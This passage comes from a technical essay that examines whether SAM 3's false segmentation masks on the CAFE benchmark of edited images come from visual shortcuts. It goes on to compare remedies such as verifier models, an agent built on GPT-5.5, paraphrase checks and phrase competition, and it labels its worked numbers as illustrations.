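1. The misleading prompt is false of the object.
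2. The model accepts the prompt as worded, including any modifier such as "living".
3. The edited cue caused the model to accept it.

If all three hold, the error is a shortcut, but the premises are not equally secure for the three kinds of edit.

### Is the prompt false?

People often name things by their shape, so a visitor who points at a marble statue and says "look at that lion" hasn't made a mistake. In *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning*, Landau, Smith and Jones (1988) asked two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults to extend a made-up name from one unfamiliar object to others. All three groups relied more on shape than on size or texture, adults most of all. The children's preference for shape was much weaker when they grouped objects without using a name, so it seems to come more from naming than from perception.

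Those objects were unfamiliar, so the experiment doesn't show that adults would call a crystal dove "a dove". Research on adjectives comes closer to that case. In *Privative Adjectives*, the linguist Barbara Partee (2010) argues that in phrases such as "stone lion" and "fake gun", the noun's meaning widens to include imitations because the adjective requires it, even though the adjective seems to cancel the noun. She points out that people ask whether a gun is real or fake, which would be an odd question if "gun" covered only real ones. On this view, whether "lion" is true of a statue can depend on the conversation.

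Image datasets follow different conventions too. According to Liang and colleagues, annotators for LVIS can label the same object "toy", "deer" and "toy deer". The version of OWLv2 in CAFE was trained partly on LVIS, so it may have learned to count a toy deer as a deer.

The convention behind SAM 3's training labels is less clear. Carion and colleagues print the six rules that a language model followed when checking whether the masks covered everything a phrase named. The rules deal with inseparable crowds, vague words, offensive labels and phrases that describe the whole picture, such as "night" or "screenshot", but none mentions statues, toys or pictures of things. A second checker judged individual masks, and none of its five possible answers distinguishes a real object from a likeness.

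Human annotators may have had a rule for statues, because their guidelines were longer, with many examples, and Carion and colleagues updated them as new problems came up. For a person in a painting, either answer was acceptable. Annotators could also reject a phrase if, after some research, they still weren't sure whether it applied. If they did that with statues, SAM 3 would have seen few labelled examples of either convention.

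Another part of the training may have favoured the stricter convention. Carion and colleagues used their concept catalogue to add broader labels to some datasets, so every canoe was also labelled a boat. The catalogue lists toys with tools and appliances, separately from animals. A toy deer would therefore probably gain the label "toy" but not "deer", and "deer" could even be marked as false for that picture.

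Liang and colleagues use qualifiers such as "living", "real" and "functional" to try to remove the ambiguity from the material edits. At least two of three reviewers had to approve each test case.

These precautions help, but a two-of-three rule can let through phrases that many people would dispute. Suppose 30% of people would object to a particular pair of prompts and the reviewers judge independently. The chance that at least two of them approve is

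0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.78.

Earlier rounds of checking would have removed some of these cases. A better check would show the pictures to people who don't know about the edits and ask, for example, "Is there a snowboarder here?" CAFE has no such human score. Carion and colleagues collected one for SA-Co/Gold by asking new annotators about roughly 1,000 false phrases in each of its seven parts. The annotators could not answer "unsure".

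The first premise is strongest for surface edits, because hardly anyone would call a suitcase with giraffe markings "a giraffe". Toys are an exception because their makers can combine features however they like, so the toy bird with tiger stripes is arguably a toy tiger.

Errors caused by editing an object's surroundings are less clearly shortcuts, because some names depend on what an object is used for. In the medical picture, SAM 3 accepted "ECG monitor" for a desktop computer. A computer screen can serve as an ECG monitor if it is connected to the right equipment, and a medical setting is reasonable evidence that it is. This reasoning doesn't justify "panda" for a polar bear in a bamboo forest, because an animal's species doesn't depend on its surroundings.

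### Did the model read the modifier?

A crystal dove is clearly not a "living dove", but using that phrase as the prompt also makes the result depend on how the model handles "living". If SAM 3 treats "living dove" as "dove" and masks the crystal dove, it is matching the object to a word that many people would also use for it. The mask is still an error, but it comes from how the model handles language.

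SAM 3 was probably trained on few examples in which words like "living" mattered. Many of its training phrases came from automatic captions and from text posted with images on the web. Someone describing an ordinary photograph of a dove would write "dove" rather than "living dove", because "living" is useful mainly when the dove might not be alive.

Liang and colleagues' instructions for the agent that operates SAM 3 suggest a similar limitation. The agent must send SAM 3 short noun phrases, with visual adjectives such as colours if necessary, and "avoid complex descriptors". "Functional bicycle" is short, but whether a bicycle works is much harder to see than whether it is red. The instructions also tell the agent that a marble statue of a person is "a sculpture, not a person". SAM 3 receives only the phrase, so it isn't given this convention.

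However, SAM 3 doesn't completely ignore modifiers. It accepted "ECG monitor" and rejected "patient monitor" for the same computer. Carion and colleagues also tried to train it not to return masks for phrases with subjective or non-visual adjectives, such as "a smart person". If that training carried over to "functional", SAM 3 would reject "functional bicycle" for a real bicycle as well as a bronze one.

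The most relevant large test is the part of SA-Co/Gold that replaces nouns and adjectives, as in "red rose" for "pink rose". The table compares recognition on these attribute phrases with the average over all seven parts.

| | Recognition, average (IL_MCC) | Recognition, attribute phrases (IL_MCC) | Localisation, attribute phrases (pmF1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 + SAM | 0.46 | 0.54 | 48.2 |
| OWLv2, partly trained on LVIS, + SAM | 0.57 | 0.63 | 56.2 |
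| DINO-X | 0.38 | 0.42 | 74.0 |
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 72.0 |
| People | 0.94 | 0.95 | 84.4 |

Of the eight models in Carion and colleagues' comparison, SAM 3 has the best recognition score on these phrases, but it is also the only one that does worse on them than it does on average. DINO-X localises the objects slightly better than SAM 3 but is much worse at judging whether the phrase applies.

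Although the score of 0.76 mixes both kinds of swap, it limits how often SAM 3 could be ignoring adjectives. Suppose 84 of every 100 phrases are false, as in SA-Co/Gold overall, and x of those have a swapped adjective. A model that accepts all x of them and makes no other errors has

IL_MCC = √(16(84 − x) / (84(16 + x))).

If half the false phrases have swapped adjectives, x is 42 and the score is 0.37. A score of 0.76 requires x to be about 9 or lower. So SAM 3 must be using at least some adjectives, unless adjective swaps make up about a tenth or less of the false phrases.

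That is good evidence about words like "pink" and "red", but weak evidence about "living", "real" and "functional". Negation raises a similar problem, because a model that overlooks "not" searches for what the user wanted to exclude. *What "Not" to Detect* describes this tendency in detectors. This makes modifier errors in SAM 3 more plausible, but does not show that they explain its results on CAFE.

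A direct test would compare "dove" with "living dove" on both the original photograph and the edited one. The original is needed because SAM 3 tends to score descriptive phrases lower even when they are accurate. The table shows two invented sets of confidence scores.

| | "Dove" | "Living dove" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live dove, either model | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Crystal dove, model that ignores the meaning of "living" | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
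| Crystal dove, model that understands "living" | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The word "living" lowers the first model's score by the same amount in both pictures, so it affects that model only as unfamiliar wording. It lowers the second model's score much more when the dove is crystal. CAFE has no results for the bare noun on material edits, so its scores can't distinguish the two models.

### Did the edit cause the error?

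Liang and colleagues don't report how often a model accepts the same misleading prompt for the unedited photograph. This is the most important missing control for surface and surroundings edits. "Snowboarder" is the wrong label for the skateboarder whether he is on a street or in snow, so if SAM 3 accepts it in both pictures, the snow may have made no difference.

SAM 3's false-positive rate of 7.9% on surroundings edits corresponds to about 47 of the 593 pictures. The table shows one possible result of the missing control, and only the total of 47 comes from CAFE.

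| | Accepted after the edit | Rejected after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted before the edit | 20 | 5 |
| Rejected before the edit | 27 | 541 |

In this example, SAM 3 would have accepted 25 of the false phrases before the edit and 47 after it. The edit would then account for a net increase of 22 pictures, or 3.7 percentage points, which is less than half of the 7.9%. If SAM 3 had accepted none of the phrases beforehand, the edit would account for the whole 7.9%.

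The control would matter even more for Grounded SAM 2, which accepted 98.1% of the misleading prompts after a change of surroundings. It would probably accept most of them for the original photographs too. If so, its errors would show that it rarely rejects anything, but would provide very little evidence about the effect of backgrounds.

Surface edits would probably hold up better, because SAM 3 is unlikely to accept "giraffe" for a plain suitcase.

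This control would take little work. Surface and surroundings edits account for 1,704 pictures, the original photographs come from existing datasets, and Liang and colleagues have already written the phrases. Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per image on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor, so the whole run would take less than a minute. The originals would first have to be resized the way Liang and colleagues resized them before editing.

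Comparing the scores themselves would also reveal when the model relies on a cue without making an error. If snow raised the score for "polar bear" from 0.05 to 0.45, SAM 3 would still reject the phrase at a threshold of 0.5. Its low false-positive rate on images with edited surroundings therefore doesn't show that it ignores surroundings.

A neutral edit is also needed because the unedited photograph can't rule out side effects of the editing. Another check would pair CAFE's existing pictures with different false phrases, such as "zebra" for the suitcase with giraffe markings. CAFE already contains 500 misleading phrases to choose from. If SAM 3 accepted "zebra" as often as "giraffe", it would be responding to something more general than giraffe markings, perhaps any animal pattern or the editing itself.

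Material edits need a different control because the misleading prompt correctly describes the original photograph. SAM 3 should accept "living dove" for a live dove, so testing that prompt on the original would not help explain the error. The outline, which is the misleading cue, was also present before the edit, so the third premise must instead be that SAM 3 kept accepting the phrase because the outline stayed the same.

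To test whether shape causes the error, researchers could replace the crystal dove with a rough lump of crystal of about the same size. If SAM 3 accepted "living dove" for the crystal dove but not for the lump, the shape would be responsible. That result would hardly be surprising, and it wouldn't settle whether the error is a shortcut, because people also use shape when they call a statue "a lion".

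A more informative test would prompt SAM 3 with the new material's name on both pictures. If it produced a mask for "crystal" on the crystal dove but not on the live one, it must have detected the change of material.

### Separating the explanations

Combining these checks would separate three explanations of the errors on material edits. The table shows what each one predicts for the dove.

| Explanation | "Dove", crystal dove | "Living dove", crystal dove | "Crystal", crystal dove and live dove |
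|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses "dove" for likenesses and understands "living" | accepts | rejects | accepts only for the crystal dove |
| The model uses "dove" for likenesses and ignores "living" | accepts | accepts | accepts only for the crystal dove |
| The model follows the outline and doesn't register the material | accepts | accepts | same answer for both |

CAFE's results count against the first explanation, since SAM 3 accepted 66.3% of the misleading prompts on material edits despite words such as "living". They can't distinguish the second from the third. Only the third is clearly a visual shortcut. Under the second, SAM 3 has the visual evidence it needs but doesn't connect it with the modifier. The second could explain some images and the third others, so researchers would need to compare the answers image by image and ask people the same questions.

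Some of this testing can be done without edited images. In del Pino and colleagues' recording of a church, SAM 3 marked statues as well as visitors when prompted with "person". Running the same footage with "living person" and "statue" would show whether SAM 3 can tell them apart when the prompt makes the distinction explicit. If "living person" still produced masks on the statues but "statue" excluded the visitors, the likely problem would be how SAM 3 handles the modifier "living".

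Using an example box instead of words wouldn't avoid the ambiguity. Carion and colleagues note that a box around a dog could mean every dog in the picture or only dogs of the same colour or breed. A box around a live dove could mean living doves or anything shaped like one.

Of the three kinds of edit, surface edits give the strongest evidence that these errors are shortcuts. Their misleading prompts are usually clearly false and don't depend on how words like "living" are defined, and the edit adds the misleading cue. Giraffe markings reliably indicate a giraffe in ordinary photographs, so they are a plausible shortcut. Surroundings edits come second. They allow the cleanest comparison because the object is supposed to stay identical, but their prompts are often close to the truth, and the surroundings can be legitimate evidence of what the object is.

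Material edits produce most of SAM 3's errors but are the weakest evidence for visual shortcuts. The best evidence of shortcuts in SAM 3 therefore comes from the roughly 114 of 1,111 surface edits on which it accepted the false phrase, excluding any where it would have accepted the same phrase before the edit.

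## What reduces false masks, and at what cost

If a user asks SAM 3 for a "living dove" and gets a mask of a crystal one, the mask is wrong whether the model relied on the outline or ignored the word "living". Developers can reduce such errors by training a model to abstain more often, checking its masks, or comparing its outputs for several phrases. Each remedy loses some correct masks, takes more computing, or does both.

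### The cost of abstaining

A model that rejects more prompts draws fewer false masks but misses more real objects. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often users name things that are in the picture. Write p for the share of prompts that are true, v for the share of true prompts the model accepts and r for the share of false ones it rejects. The model then makes the right yes-or-no decision on

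p·v + (1 − p)·r

of all prompts. In Wu and colleagues' seven tasks, switching off SAM 3's presence score raised v from 0.359 to 0.905 and lowered r from 0.996 to 0.224. The two settings do equally well when

0.359p + 0.996(1 − p) = 0.905p + 0.224(1 − p),

which gives a p of about 0.59. If more than 59% of prompts were true, SAM 3 would be right more often on those tasks without its main defence against false phrases. That assumes both errors are equally harmful. If a false mask were five times as harmful as a missed object, the break-even point would be 88%.

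Those tasks use phrases such as "camouflaged object", which SAM 3 rarely accepts, so the figures don't apply to ordinary nouns. The share of true prompts also affects how useful a benchmark result is. True prompts make up 16% of SA-Co/Gold and 50% of CAFE, but people editing their own photographs probably name things they can see. A remedy that improves either score could therefore leave them worse off.

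### Training on false phrases

SESAME, whose developers trained it partly on false expressions, had the lowest confusion scores in HalluSegBench's results, but it also seems to miss objects that are present. Adding its confusion score to ΔIoU, the drop in IoU from the true name to the false one, gives an upper limit on its IoU for the true name. This works because Li and colleagues' confusion score can't be lower than the false mask's IoU. With M again standing for the object's area, and C and N for the parts of the false mask on and off the object,

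C / (M + N) ≤ C / M ≤ (3C + N) / 3M.

When the name changed, SESAME had a ΔIoU of 0.42 and a confusion score of 0.20, which add up to an upper limit of 0.62 on its average IoU for the true name. This limit is at least 0.75 for each of the other seven models. These limits are not measurements, and either loose outlines or missed objects could lower IoU. Still, the most likely explanation is that SESAME became more cautious in general as well as better at recognising false phrases.

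Li and colleagues trained RobustSeg on edited pictures as well as false phrases. Their method, counterfactual fine-tuning, uses the same four combinations of picture and phrase that HalluSegBench uses for testing. Each phrase is true of one picture and false of the other, and each picture appears with one true phrase and one false one. A model that always accepts, or that decides from the phrase alone, is therefore right only half the time. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by rejecting whatever sounds unlikely. Li and colleagues' objection to training on false phrases alone was that it allows this shortcut.

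They report that RobustSeg reduced hallucinations (masks for things that aren't there) by 30% and also segmented better on FP-RefCOCO. The 1,934 training pairs and the HalluSegBench test pairs come from the same editing process, so RobustSeg might have learned to use traces of editing. For instance, it could accept the phrase that suits the scene when the picture looks untouched, and the other phrase when it looks edited. The FP-RefCOCO result is more reassuring because that dataset uses ordinary photographs, where this rule wouldn't help.

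Researchers use other training methods to reduce shortcuts in classifiers. Group-robust training focuses on the combination of label and cue that the model handles worst, and last-layer retraining refits only the final layer on data where the cue no longer predicts the label. It is unclear how well either would work on a text-prompted segmenter. Achara and colleagues' bird models confused the two kinds of bird less often when trained on balanced backgrounds, so balancing the data can help a segmenter with a few fixed classes. But SAM 3's main training set has about 4 million different phrases, too many for people to label the misleading cues for each one by hand.

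### Checking the masks with a second model

Carion and colleagues built two AI verifiers to speed up the labelling of SAM 3's training data, then tested adding them to the finished model. They fine-tuned both verifiers from Llama 3.2, a Meta language model, on human annotators' decisions. One checks whether a set of masks covers everything the phrase names, and the other checks whether an individual mask is good enough and fits the phrase.

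To check whether a phrase's concept is in the image, they give the first verifier the image and the phrase but no masks. If the concept is present, an empty set of masks is incomplete, so the verifier's probability of "not exhaustive" can replace SAM 3's presence score. They then run the second verifier on each remaining mask and delete those it rejects. The table gives cgF1, the combined score for recognition and localisation, on SA-Co/Gold and three of its seven parts.

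| | SAM 3 | With the new presence score | With mask checks as well | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven parts | 54.0 | 61.2 | 62.3 | 72.8 |
| Attribute phrases | 54.2 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Sports equipment | 63.0 | 67.5 | 67.2 | 80.4 |
| Crowded scenes | 60.3 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 70.4 |

The verifiers close 44% of the gap between SAM 3 and people, and almost all of the improvement comes from the new presence score. The gain is largest on attribute phrases, such as "pink flamingo" when the picture shows a pink rose. The verifiers raise recognition on these phrases from 0.76 to 0.92, compared with 0.95 for people. The pictures therefore contained enough evidence to correct most of SAM 3's mistakes.

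In crowded scenes, recognition fell only from 0.90 to 0.89, and deleting masks slightly lowered the combined score for attribute phrases and sports equipment. The extra computing is a bigger drawback. Each phrase needs one pass through a language model and each mask needs another, so a photograph of 50 birds could need 51 passes.

Some of the gain may come from learning the annotators' conventions, because the verifiers were trained on decisions from the same labelling project that produced the test. Knowing those conventions helps on SA-Co/Gold but might not help with a crystal dove if the annotators had no settled rule for likenesses.

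Developers can avoid the extra computing at inference by using the verifiers to clean the training data instead. Carion and colleagues tested this by excluding food and drink from the training of both SAM 3 and the verifiers. They then trained separate models on SAM 3's unchecked food labels, on labels the verifiers had cleaned, and on labels people had checked and corrected. The model trained on the verifiers' labels eventually caught up with the one trained on human labels, while the unchecked labels gave much poorer results. The method worked best when half the training data were high-quality labels from other subjects.

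Verifiers also reduce the time annotators spend collecting false phrases. In the same subject area, each false phrase took 30 seconds of annotators' time when people did all the checking and 6 seconds when AI verifiers did most of it. However, a model trained this way may learn any false phrase that the verifiers wrongly accept.

People can correct masks too. Carion and colleagues simulated a user who draws boxes around missed objects to include them and around false masks to exclude them. SAM 3 uses each box as an example, so one correction can remove several similar errors. After three boxes, cgF1 was 21.6 points higher than with text alone. This works only if the user notices the error, and *CASE* found that SAM 3 responds inconsistently to exclusion boxes.

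### An agent that checks SAM 3's masks

Liang and colleagues used GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, to control SAM 3. The resulting agent, CAFE-SAM3, has up to ten turns per prompt and takes one action per turn. It can send SAM 3 a phrase, zoom in on the masks that come back, return some of them, or report that there is no match. It must try at least one phrase before it answers and zoom in before it returns a mask. If it runs out of turns, SAM 3's latest masks become the answer.

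On CAFE, the agent raised cgF1 from 38.5 to 63.3. The table shows results for valid and misleading prompts separately. The shares of valid prompts are calculated from the published false-positive rates and recognition scores, in the same way as for SAM 3 alone.

| Edit | Valid prompts accepted: SAM 3 (%) | Agent (%) | Misleading prompts accepted: SAM 3 (%) | Agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 88 | 99 | 10.3 | 8.1 |
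| Surroundings | 94 | 99 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| Material | 42 | 91 | 66.3 | 29.2 |
| All | 80 | 97 | 21.2 | 13.5 |

From these figures, the agent seems to help more with accepting valid prompts than with rejecting misleading ones, whereas Liang and colleagues conclude that it mainly improves the rejection of false phrases. With the agent, acceptance across all edits rose 17 points for valid prompts and fell 8 points for misleading ones. Even on material edits, where false acceptances fell most, the gain on valid prompts was larger than that drop.

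The agent can change the phrase, which probably explains much of this. When SAM 3 finds nothing for "amethyst crystal", GPT-5.5 can try "statue" or "bird" and then judge whether the mask shows amethyst. SAM 3 only has to outline the object, which it does well when given a familiar name.

That freedom may also explain why the agent accepted more misleading prompts after a change of surroundings, about 71 of 593 compared with 47. Liang and colleagues instruct it to mark a related object when a request is slightly inaccurate, and to report no match only when the mismatch is clear and fundamental. Skateboarders and snowboarders are closely related, so this instruction could lead the agent to accept one for the other. Nearly half of the increase comes from masks that are not on the edited object, so the agent may sometimes be marking something else in the scene that loosely fits. Repeating the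 test without that instruction would show how much it matters.

The agent also has information that SAM 3 lacks. Its instructions include a warning that an object's surface, surroundings or material may have changed, which covers all three kinds of edit in CAFE, and examples such as a car in camouflage vinyl that is still a car. The 63.3 is therefore the score of an agent prepared for this test. A fairer comparison would use the general-purpose SAM 3 Agent that Carion and colleagues had already built, which proposes phrases and inspects masks similarly. The SAM 3 Agent's results depend heavily on its language model. On ReasonSeg, a test of indirect descriptions, it scored 63.0 with a small version of Qwen2.5-VL and 74.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

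The extra turns removed a false mask in one published example but not in another. When the prompt was "ECG monitor" and SAM 3 outlined a desktop computer, GPT-5.5 identified the screen as an ordinary computer, tried "patient monitor", got no mask and correctly reported no match. When the prompt was "toy tiger", GPT-5.5 described a striped toy bird as tiger-like before SAM 3 had returned anything. It then zoomed in, treated the stripes as confirmation and accepted the mask, without mentioning the beak or wings.

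The agent's remaining errors on material edits may reflect real confusion about the object. The agent rejected about 9% of the valid prompts and put a false mask on the object for 25.8% of the misleading ones. If these errors were unrelated, both would occur on about 2% of the images, or slightly more if valid prompts with badly placed masks are included, but both occurred on 6.8%. SAM 3's two kinds of error occurred together about as often as expected by chance.

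The agent makes at least three calls to GPT-5.5 to return a mask and at least two to reject a prompt. Liang and colleagues don't report the running time or price, but these calls must take far longer than SAM 3's 30 milliseconds per image. The agent is therefore better suited to checking a few important masks than to processing live video.

### Repeating the prompt in other words

Another check, which takes fewer resources, is to prompt SAM 3 for the same concept in different words. Shykula, Kohut and colleagues call their version Equivalent-Prompt Confirmation in *Calibrating Promptable Concept Segmentation via Paraphrase Consistency* (2026). They found that most of SAM 3's false masks on SA-Co/Gold have confidence scores from 0.2 up to 0.6. For a mask in that range, they run SAM 3 again on a few paraphrases written in advance, and keep the mask only if at least one paraphrase produces a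 mask of the same region. For example, "apricot fruit" can confirm a mask for "apricot".

The procedure needs no training and removed 35% of false masks. Precision rose by 8.1 percentage points and F1 by 2.1. Confidence scores also became more accurate, as the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of correct masks fell from 0.140 to 0.114.

The much smaller gain in F1, which also counts missed objects, suggests that the procedure lost some correct masks. If precision and recall both started at 0.65, for example, these gains would mean that recall fell to about 0.62. Recall might not have fallen if it started far below precision. The procedure also requires extra runs of SAM 3, though these take much less compute than repeated calls to a large language model.

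Prompting with paraphrases can catch an error that depends on the wording. For example, SAM 3 marked the computer for only one of "ECG monitor" and "patient monitor", though the two aren't exact synonyms. Paraphrases are much less likely to catch an error that occurs with all of them. If snow or a bear's outline leads SAM 3 to accept "polar bear", the same cue also supports "white bear" and "Arctic bear". Agreement between the results then shows that the phrases mean the same thing, but doesn't show that they describe the toy correctly.

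Adding paraphrases can make the problem worse, because one confirmation is enough. Suppose each paraphrase has a 20% chance of reproducing a false mask. With five independent paraphrases, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67.

The method also leaves masks with a confidence of 0.6 or more unchanged. SAM 3 masked the teddy bear as a "polar bear" with high confidence, so Shykula and colleagues' procedure probably wouldn't have tested that mask.

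### Making phrases compete

Comparing "polar bear" with "teddy bear" is more informative than comparing it with another name for a polar bear. CoCo-SAM3, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, makes such comparisons at every pixel without retraining SAM 3. It starts with a list of candidate classes, and a language model adds synonyms for each. It then measures how well each class's names match the features at that pixel, taken from a middle layer of SAM 3's image encoder, and converts the results into shares π that add up to 1. The class with the highest total score gets the pixel:

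score = log(P / (1 − P)) + 0.7 log π + z.

P is SAM 3's own value for the pixel, and z is the log-odds of the presence score, log(presence / (1 − presence)). The table shows the calculation for one pixel on the teddy bear, using invented values and leaving out z.

| Candidate | P | log(P / (1 − P)) | π | 0.7 log π | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Polar bear" | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.20 | −1.13 | 1.07 |
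| "Teddy bear" | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.80 | −0.16 | 1.58 |

SAM 3's own values are higher for "polar bear", but "teddy bear" wins the comparison. A misleading presence score could change that. If snow raised the presence score for "polar bear" to 0.95 while "teddy bear" stayed at 0.90, z would add 2.94 to "polar bear" and 2.20 to "teddy bear", and "polar bear" would win by 4.01 to 3.78. The comparison also uses features from SAM 3's own encoder, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

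On eight standard segmentation tests, CoCo-SAM3 raised average IoU from 57.5 to 64.3 out of 100. Processing time rose only from 902 to 934 milliseconds per image, because the synonyms don't require SAM 3 to draw more masks. Most of the improvement came from competition between classes, which raised the average on five of the tests from 53.3 to 60.4. Adding synonyms raised it to 61.8.

These tests use fixed lists of classes rather than misleading phrases. The gain averaged 3.9 points on the three tests with a background class, meaning a pixel could belong to none of the named classes, and 8.5 points on the five without one. The tests differ in other ways too, but we would expect this gap if the method is better at choosing between names than at rejecting them all.

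If a user types only "polar bear", no other candidate competes with it, so π is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the correction has no effect. A language model given the picture could add likely rivals such as "teddy bear" to the list, but the result would then depend on whether that model recognised the toy.
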